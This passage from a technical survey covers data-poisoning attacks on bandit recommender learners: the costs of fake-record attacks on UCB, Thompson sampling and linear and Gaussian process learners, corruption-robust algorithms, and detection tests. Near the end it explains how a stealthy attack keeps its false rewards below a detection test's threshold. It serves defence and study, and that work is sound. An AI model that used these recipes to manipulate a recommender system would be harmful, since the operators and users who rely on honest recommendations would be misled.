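Lowering the rivals is enough when the target earns well above the floor. The attacker then needs on the order of K log T/μ² fake records, where μ is the amount by which the target's mean exceeds the floor. This number grows rapidly as μ shrinks, because a rival's average can't go below the floor and the attacker must add more records to shrink the rival's bonus. In the experiments, the target was the film *Glitter*, which 1.6% of raters liked. With nine rivals, σ = 0.5 and a million rounds, an attacker using only fake zeros would need about 580,000 of them.

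Fake praise for the target reduces this number. Suppose the target earns nothing and the attacker wants its average to stay at least ρ above the floor until the end. By then, about T genuine rewards have diluted the fake ones. If R is the width of the reward range, the attacker needs about ρT/R records with the highest reward. Each rival's bonus must then fit below ρ, which takes 9σ² log T/ρ² records with the lowest reward. For K arms, the total is

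ρT/R + (K − 1) · 9σ² log T / ρ².

The table gives both terms for ten arms, with T = 1,000,000, σ = 0.5 and R = 1.

| Height ρ | Fake praise for the target | Fake zeros for the rivals | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 20,000 | 699,000 | 719,000 |
| 0.04 | 40,000 | 175,000 | 215,000 |
| 0.08 | 80,000 | 44,000 | 124,000 |
| 0.16 | 160,000 | 11,000 | 171,000 |

Setting the derivative to zero gives ρ = (18Rσ²(K − 1) log T / T)^(1/3), or about 0.082 here. At this value of ρ, the praise adds exactly twice as much to the attack cost as the zeros do, and the total attack cost is of order T^(2/3)·(K log T)^(1/3).

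No attack on UCB can do better to leading order when the target is this close to the floor. Zeng and colleagues prove this by examining the final round, much as Zuo does. If UCB chooses the target in that round, the target's score is some height ρ above the floor and every rival's score must be below that height, so the attacker faces the same two costs. Any attack that achieves the minimum therefore puts about two-thirds of its records on the target.

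An attack on Thompson sampling takes the same order of fake records, split the same way. Against ε-greedy, the attacker needs only about √(TK log T) records, or some 31,000 in the example, half of them praise. ε-greedy has no exploration bonus, so the zeros only have to outweigh the few genuine rewards that random exploration collects. An online attacker with unlimited rewards, however, needs more corruption to steer ε-greedy than UCB.

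In the 2026 experiments, UCB chose *Glitter* in every round after the start. An online attacker that reported zero for every other film did much worse, since the learner was still choosing other films nearly half the time after a million rounds.

These results assume that the genuine log is short. In the experiments it held five records per film, or 50 in all, so almost all the records the learner started from were fake. With so few genuine records, the attacker's formula also calls for as many fake records for a good target as for a worthless one. For a target with a mean of 0.6, it would call for fewer only after the log held about 85 genuine records of that target. Zeng and colleagues leave open how the number of fake records needed changes when the genuine log is long, as is more common for a system that has been running for some time.

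### Linear and Gaussian process learners

All the bounds in this section are for learners that treat their arms as unrelated. *Practical Adversarial Attacks on Stochastic Bandits via Fake Data Injection* lists the extension to contextual bandits as an open problem.

The lower bound of order √T on what attackers can guarantee without knowing the learner does carry over to contextual learners like Exp4. This is because Exp4 behaves like Exp3 when each expert always recommends the same arm and no two experts share an arm.

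The attackability test of Wang, Xu and Wang gives a much stronger bound for LinUCB with shared parameters when the largest gap is negative, because an attack then cannot succeed with a sublinear total change.

The bounds for UCB don't transfer to LinUCB with separate parameters for each arm, because they rely on a bonus that grows with log t while an arm isn't chosen. In Garcelon and colleagues' version of LinUCB, the confidence width for a rival arm depends only on that arm's own data. With a single constant feature and no limit on rewards, one large enough reduction in the rival's reward stops the learner from choosing it again, and the size of that reduction doesn't grow with T. With more features, the attacker would have to do this for every direction the contexts cover. The required reduction does grow with T if the operator sets a stricter confidence level for a longer horizon.

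GP-UCB's bonus grows over time, so the argument from the last round should apply to a point that the learner has tried once. With the settings of Han and Scarlett's experiments and λ = 0.01, the bonus at such a point is only about 0.18 after 300 rounds. The attacker would have to lower the predicted reward there by the point's lead over the target plus roughly 0.18. This calculation covers only one isolated point, and the learner would go on to try its neighbours.

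## What robust learners withstand and how attacks show in the data

UCB and ε-greedy were not designed to resist attacks, so the lower bounds above only describe how much tampering they happen to withstand. Robust learners have a guarantee that their regret stays below a stated limit if the attacker's changes add up to at most a corruption budget C over the whole run. This regret is calculated from the true rewards, not the altered ones.

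### Why regret has to grow with the budget

Suppose one of K arms always earns 1 and the others always earn 0. The attacker reports 0 the first C times the learner chooses the good arm, so all the arms look identical until the learner has chosen that arm more than C times. The learner can't tell which arm to keep trying, so on average it chooses worthless arms on the order of K·C times. *Stochastic Linear Bandits Robust to Adversarial Attacks* proves a similar bound for a linear problem with d arms and d features, where any learner, even one that knows C, has regret of order d·C with probability at least ½. An adversary who acts before the choice would have to corrupt the good arm's reward every round, whether or not the learner chose that arm, and would use up its budget after C rounds.

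The basic defence is to widen the confidence intervals. If the learner has chosen an arm n times, reward changes totalling C can shift the arm's average by at most C/n. A learner that adds C/n to each confidence radius therefore keeps the true means inside its intervals. Lykouris and colleagues used this idea in an elimination learner that takes C as an input.

The table applies it to the earlier example of a target with a click rate of 0.3 and a rival with 0.8. The calculation uses Slivkins's confidence radius and a million rounds, and leaves out random fluctuations.

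| | Ordinary UCB | UCB widened for C = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Clicks lost when nobody attacks | 55 | 1,260 |
| Clicks an attacker must erase to promote the target | 250 | 3,600 |

The widened learner withstands an attacker who erases only 1,000 clicks, as guaranteed, but one who erases 3,600 still succeeds. Proofs of robustness and proofs of successful attacks can both be correct because the operator chooses C, and an attacker can exceed it.

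Some of the regret in the first row is unavoidable. Corruption of total size 2R can ruin a learner whose guaranteed regret without an attack is R (see the section on shared parameters). An operator who wants a guarantee against changes totalling 10,000 must therefore accept a learner whose guaranteed regret on clean data is at least about 5,000.

### Linear learners with a fixed set of arms

Robust Phased Elimination, from the same paper, works in epochs, each about twice as long as the one before. In each epoch it picks a small set of arms whose features cover all directions well, plays each of them a planned number of times and averages the rewards. It then estimates the parameters using only that epoch's data and permanently discards every arm whose predicted reward is too far below the best.

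In an epoch of m rounds, the attacker can shift these estimates by order C/m, so the learner keeps any arm whose estimate trails the best by no more than that plus an allowance for noise. Playing the surviving arms can then add about C/m to the regret in each further round, or about C per epoch. Over about log T epochs, this adds up to order C log T. Including all but the smallest factors, the regret is of order √(dT) + d^(3/2)·C log T.

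If C is unknown, the learner starts with a large guess and halves it as the epochs grow. An attacker can wait until the guess falls below the true C, which happens when epochs last about T/C rounds. The attacker can then make the learner discard the best arm, but only in favour of one that is worse by about C²/T. Over T rounds this adds up to C², and the theorem's regret bound includes this term. The learner therefore tolerates corruption up to almost order √T when C is unknown, and up to almost order T when C is known.

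The theorem for unknown C is of little use at ordinary horizons. It requires C to be at most √T / (4d(log log d + 18) log T). With five features and a million rounds, this limit is 0.2, which is less than the corruption from erasing one click. The limit reaches 1 only after about 40 million rounds.

In simulations from 2020 with five features, 50 arms, 40,000 rounds and C = 150, Robust Phased Elimination had about the same average regret as LinUCB and Thompson sampling, but it did better in the worst two of ten runs. In those runs, its regret had levelled off by the end, while the regret of the other two was still rising linearly. This was despite the attacker improving its chances against the robust learner by waiting until the learner's guess of C had fallen below 150.

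### When the contexts change

Robust Phased Elimination has to choose the same feature vectors many times, which it can't do if every user brings new ones. *Robust Stochastic Linear Contextual Bandits Under Adversarial Attacks* (Ding, Hsieh and Sharpnack, 2022) instead widens LinUCB's confidence intervals in proportion to C. Its guarantee covers altered contexts as well as altered rewards.

When C is unknown, they propose RobustBandit, which restarts LinUCB at fixed intervals. Before each restart, a second bandit algorithm, Exp3, picks a guess for C from the list 0, 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on, favouring guesses that have earned more reward. The analysis assumes that altered rewards stay between 0 and 1 and that altered contexts stay within the length limit, since values outside these ranges would reveal the attack. The size of a context attack is the sum of the changes to every arm's features.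 When all K arms share the same context, stretching it therefore counts K times as much as under Garcelon and colleagues' measure.

Jiafan He and colleagues found a better method in 2022. A false reward does most harm when its feature vector is unlike those the learner has seen, because few other records can outweigh it. Their learner gives such records less weight in the regression. It caps each record's weight at a parameter a divided by the learner's uncertainty in the direction of the feature vector, which limits the total effect of corruption on the estimate to a·C. With a = √d/C, this effect is no larger than that of ordinary noise, so the confidence intervals don't have to widen with C. The learner still needs a value for C, but guessing √T doesn't raise the order of its regret and protects it against any smaller amount of total corruption.

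Varied contexts can make these precautions unnecessary. *Stochastic Linear Bandits Robust to Adversarial Attacks* also analyses a greedy learner, which always chooses the arm with the highest predicted reward and never explores. It assumes that small random variations in the features keep the data informative in every direction, by at least λ₀. The attacker then can't stop the learner from collecting evidence about any coefficient, and false records lose their influence as genuine ones accumulate, even if the learner doesn't know C.

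The table compares the bounds, without constants or logarithmic factors. The last column gives their values for ten features, a million rounds and C = 100.

| Learner | Knows C? | Bound on regret | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robust Phased Elimination (fixed arms) | Yes | √(dT) + d^(3/2)·C | 6,300 |
| Robust Phased Elimination (fixed arms) | No | √(dT) + d^(3/2)·C + C² | 16,300 |
| LinUCB with widened intervals | Yes | d(C + 1)√T | over 1,000,000 |
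| RobustBandit | No | √d·(C + 1)·T^(3/4) + d^(3/2)·C·T^(1/4) | over 1,000,000 |
| Weighted regression | Yes | d√T + dC | 11,000 |
| Weighted regression, guess of √T | No | d√T + d·√T, if C is at most √T | 20,000 |
| Greedy learner, varied contexts | No | (√(dT) + C)/λ₀ | 32,600 or more |

The greedy learner's figure uses λ₀ = 0.1, the largest value possible for ten features if feature vectors have length at most 1. The bound is meaningless if λ₀ is zero. Ding and colleagues object that the diversity condition rarely holds, because the learner sees rewards only for the contexts it selects, which are a biased sample.

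Still, the 2020 experiments suggest that natural variety in the contexts can be enough for a learner to recover. In each of 20,000 rounds, the learner recommended one of 30 films drawn at random from the 1,682 in a MovieLens dataset. Without any artificial variation, the greedy learner, LinUCB and Thompson sampling all recovered from attacks with C = 150. Stronger attacks may exist, according to the paper. In simulations where the contexts lacked random variation, the most damaging attack was still causing steady losses after 5,000 rounds.

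All these bounds assume that the arms share parameters. A learner with separate parameters for each arm fits the same model if each arm has its own block of features, but d then becomes K times as large. With ten arms and 30 features per arm, d is 300.

The attack budget a learner is guaranteed to withstand can be far below the budget a known attack needs. RobustBandit's regret is sublinear only while the attack budget C grows more slowly than T^(1/4), which is about 32 for a million rounds. Garcelon and colleagues' reward attack on ordinary LinUCB needs a budget on the order of log² T, or about 190, so even an attack designed for an unprotected learner uses more than RobustBandit is guaranteed to withstand. Ignoring constants, T^(1/4) overtakes log² T only after about 200 billion rounds. The general steering attack, whose budget scales with the learner's regret, would need on the order of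 T^(3/4) against RobustBandit, or about 32,000 for a million rounds. Neither theorem covers budgets between 32 and 32,000.

For rankings, *Online Learning to Rank under Corruption* proposes a cascading learner that replaces plain averages with a combination of means and medians. Its regret grows by a term that depends on the total corruption.

### Gaussian process learners

*Corruption-Tolerant Gaussian Process Bandit Optimization* (Bogunovic, Krause and Scarlett, 2020) proves that GP-UCB becomes more robust if its confidence bounds widen with C. It also introduces Fast-Slow GP-UCB for cases where C is unknown. That algorithm's regret bound is about C + 1 times the ordinary one. The bound assumes that the adversary can't see the current choice, so it doesn't cover Han and Scarlett's attackers, who see the chosen point.

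Bogunovic, Li and colleagues (2022) reduced the corruption term in the regret bound from C√(Tγ) to C·γ^(3/2), where γ is the maximum information gain after T rounds. For a Matérn kernel, this is an improvement when the number of dimensions is below 2ν. In two dimensions with ν = 5/2 and 300 rounds, the factor multiplying C falls from about 39 to 12, ignoring constants. If f ranges from 0 to 1, regret can't exceed 300, so the bound is uninformative once C passes about 25. A guarantee based on the total size of the changes also doesn't help against a single enormous change, which is the case Ezzerg and colleagues built their learners to handle.

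In an appendix, Han and Scarlett tested two simple defences on a one-dimensional function. They added a constant of 0.5, 2 or 8 to βₜ, which widens the confidence bounds, and raised the learner's assumed noise variance from 0.01 to 0.1 or 1. With wider bounds, the attacks were slightly less successful and needed slightly more perturbation. The weak effect is unsurprising, because even the largest constant only doubles the exploration bonus in round 100.

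A higher assumed noise variance makes the learner give less weight to each reward. With a single observation and a noise variance of 1, a false reduction of 0.4 lowers the prediction at that point by 0.2 instead of 0.4. Raising the assumed variance worked much better against the two Subtraction attacks than against Clipping or Aggressive Subtraction. Han and Scarlett's explanation is that the learner can treat a few local dips as noise, whereas the other attacks lower the function over most of its domain. Combining both defences helped most against Subtraction.

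*Robust Satisficing Gaussian Process Bandits Under Adversarial Attacks* addresses an attacker who moves the chosen point but leaves the observation correct. No learner can always reach the optimum against this attacker. If there are only two settings and the attacker can always replace the better one, the learner never gets to observe it. The goal is therefore a good enough result, meaning one that is at least a threshold τ that the operator sets.

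Suppose the threshold τ is 0.6. One setting scores 1.0 but drops below τ if the attacker shifts it by 0.1, and another scores 0.7 but stays above τ for shifts up to 0.3. An ordinary learner favours the first. One of the paper's two algorithms favours the second, because it looks for the setting that stays above τ under the largest possible shift. The other algorithm minimises a setting's fragility, which is the largest shortfall below τ per unit of shift. Both use upper confidence bounds in place of the unknown function, and neither requires knowing how far the attacker can move a point.

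The paper measures failure by lenient regret, which adds up every shortfall below τ, and by robust satisficing regret, which counts only the shortfall beyond what the least fragile setting would allow for a shift of that size. One of its bounds is sublinear but requires conditions on the attacker and τ, while another holds for any attacker but grows with the size of the shifts. Neither algorithm defends against false rewards.

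### Accepting a permanent loss

Zuo gives up the no-regret property. The smoothed response chooses the arm with the best average most of the time and each other arm with a small fixed probability ρ. After T rounds, every arm has at least about ρT observations, so any sublinear amount of corruption shifts its average by an amount that shrinks to zero as T grows. With ρ = ε/K, the learner gets at least 1 − ε of the best possible reward, minus a sublinear term. The method doesn't need the amount of corruption, C, as an input.

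The drawback is that the learner never stops exploring. Zuo's simulations used two arms with click rates of 0.5 and 0.2, 100,000 rounds and an attacker who erased up to 1,000 clicks on the better arm. The table gives rough calculations for these settings, counting true clicks and ignoring random fluctuations. The UCB calculation uses Slivkins's confidence radius.

| Learner | Clicks without an attack | Clicks under attack |
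|---|---|---|
| UCB | 49,900 | 20,200 |
| Smoothed response, ρ = 0.05 | 48,500 | 30,500 |
| Smoothed response, ρ = 0.2 | 44,000 | 41,000 |

With ρ = 0.05, the learner tries the better arm so rarely that the attacker's 1,000 erasures last 40,000 rounds, and the false zeros outweigh the genuine clicks for another 27,000. The guarantee for this setting is 90% of the best reward, but the learner gets only 61% because the sublinear term is still large. With ρ = 0.2, it recovers after about 17,000 rounds. In Zuo's simulations, too, more exploration speeds up recovery but increases the long-run loss.

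His alternative, the quantal response, explores promising arms more than hopeless ones. It chooses each arm with probability proportional to exp(λ × the arm's average ÷ the best average), where λ = 2 ln(K/ε). For ε = 0.1, the learner chooses the worse arm in less than 3% of rounds when there is no attack. But once the attacker has pushed the better arm's average to zero, the learner tries that arm only about once in 400 rounds. In 100,000 rounds it would collect about 250 records of that arm, too few to exhaust the attacker's budget. The defence therefore fails at this horizon, though the guarantee still holds for long enough ones.

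### What each attack leaves behind

An operator can also look for the attack in the data. The table lists the most useful trace of each kind of attack and what can hide it.

| Attack | What to look for | What can hide it |
|---|---|---|
| Replacing rivals' rewards with zero-mean noise | Averages far below those in older data, or rewards that don't vary with context | No older data, or rewards that are normally near zero |
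| Adaptive reductions, as in ACE | Rivals' rewards that start low and rise | Few records of the rivals |
| Two-stage attack on shared parameters | A jump in many arms' rewards, including the target's | A short first stage and noisy rewards |
| Stretching contexts | Unusually long contexts whose rewards are no higher | Genuine contexts of very different lengths |
| Altering one user's context | Differences from the site's own record of that user | No such record |
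| Swapping actions | Differences between the arm chosen and the arm shown | No trustworthy record of what the user saw |
| Erasing clicks | Popular items that suddenly get few or no clicks | New items |
| Replacing listed items | A fall in total clicks | No earlier baseline |
| Adding fake records | Bursts of ratings for an arm, or more records than choices | Genuine ratings from outside the system |
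| Clipping a Gaussian process learner's rewards | Many different settings with nearly equal scores | A genuine plateau |

Zero-mean replacement is the hardest reward attack to detect from the data alone, because the false rewards look like those of a genuinely poor arm. Garcelon and colleagues point out that very low rewards are normal in advertising but would stand out in some other applications. They consider their adaptive attack easier to detect because its rewards drift, and they suggest that an operator with existing data on each arm compare the arm's old and new average rewards.

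This comparison doesn't catch stretched contexts, because the rewards are genuine and an arm's average reward doesn't change. The operator has to check the relationship between context and reward instead. LinUCB's prediction errors look normal if all of a rival's records are stretched, but not if it also has older, genuine records. If the rival is worth 0.8 and the attacker stretches a context by a factor of 4, a learner trained on genuine data predicts 3.2 and receives 0.8. This error shrinks as stretched records accumulate, so the operator has to detect it early. An attacker can also keep every altered context within the length limit, as in Garcelon and colleagues' clipped version, so checking the limit alone won't detect the attack.

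### Testing an arm's running average

*Stealthy Adversarial Attacks on Stochastic Multi-Armed Bandits* (Wang, Wang and Wang, 2024) turns the comparison of averages into a formal test. After each round, the learner draws an interval around every arm's average, with the radius β(n) from Jun and colleagues' attack. It raises an alarm if an arm's intervals so far no longer share a common point. Without an attack, all the intervals contain their arms' true means with probability at least 1 − δ, so the chance of a false alarm during the whole run is at most δ.

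In the example from the first section, this test detects Jun and colleagues' attack on UCB at the first false reward. The rival's first reward is a genuine 0.8, which gives an interval from 0.49 to 1.11. The attacker then reports −1.65, which lowers the average to −0.42 and gives an interval from −0.67 to −0.17, so the two intervals don't overlap. In 2024 simulations with ten and 30 arms, the test detected this attack with high probability.

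Wang and colleagues prove that an attack on UCB1 can't succeed undetected with only a small total change to the rewards if the first arm's first recorded reward exceeds the target's mean by more than β(1). When that reward is lower, they give an attack that usually succeeds with a total change of order log T. The attacker subtracts a fixed amount from the rewards of every non-target arm except the first, from the start, so that each arm's record looks like that of a genuinely poor arm. The attacker lowers the first arm's rewards only as far as the detection test allows. In the simulations, this attack went undetected throughout. Wang and colleagues also construct learners against which a stealthy attack almost always succeeds, so the protection depends on the algorithm as well as on the test.

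The condition on the first reward makes the theorem useless for clicks. With ten arms, σ = 0.5 and δ = 0.05, β(1) is about 1.8, and no click can exceed the target's mean by that much. The condition also relies on the first reward being genuine. If an attacker replaces every reward from a rival arm with zero-mean noise, including the first, the test raises an alarm no more often than on clean data.

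Running averages also respond slowly to attacks that start late. Suppose a rival has 1,000 genuine records with a click rate of 0.8, and the attacker then erases every click. With two arms, σ = 0.5 and δ = 0.05, the test raises an alarm only after the learner chooses the rival about 300 more times. Checking the new records separately is much faster, because at a click rate of 0.8, twelve records in a row would all be misses by chance about once in 250 million times.

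A dozen misses could also come from a stale headline or a broken link, and a statistical test on the rewards can't distinguish these causes from an attack. The operator needs a second source, such as a server log that the attacker can't access. Checks against it can be infrequent. Rangi and colleagues proved that a learner able to verify rewards against a trusted source needs only on the order of log T checks to keep its regret at order log T, however much the attacker changes the unverified rewards.
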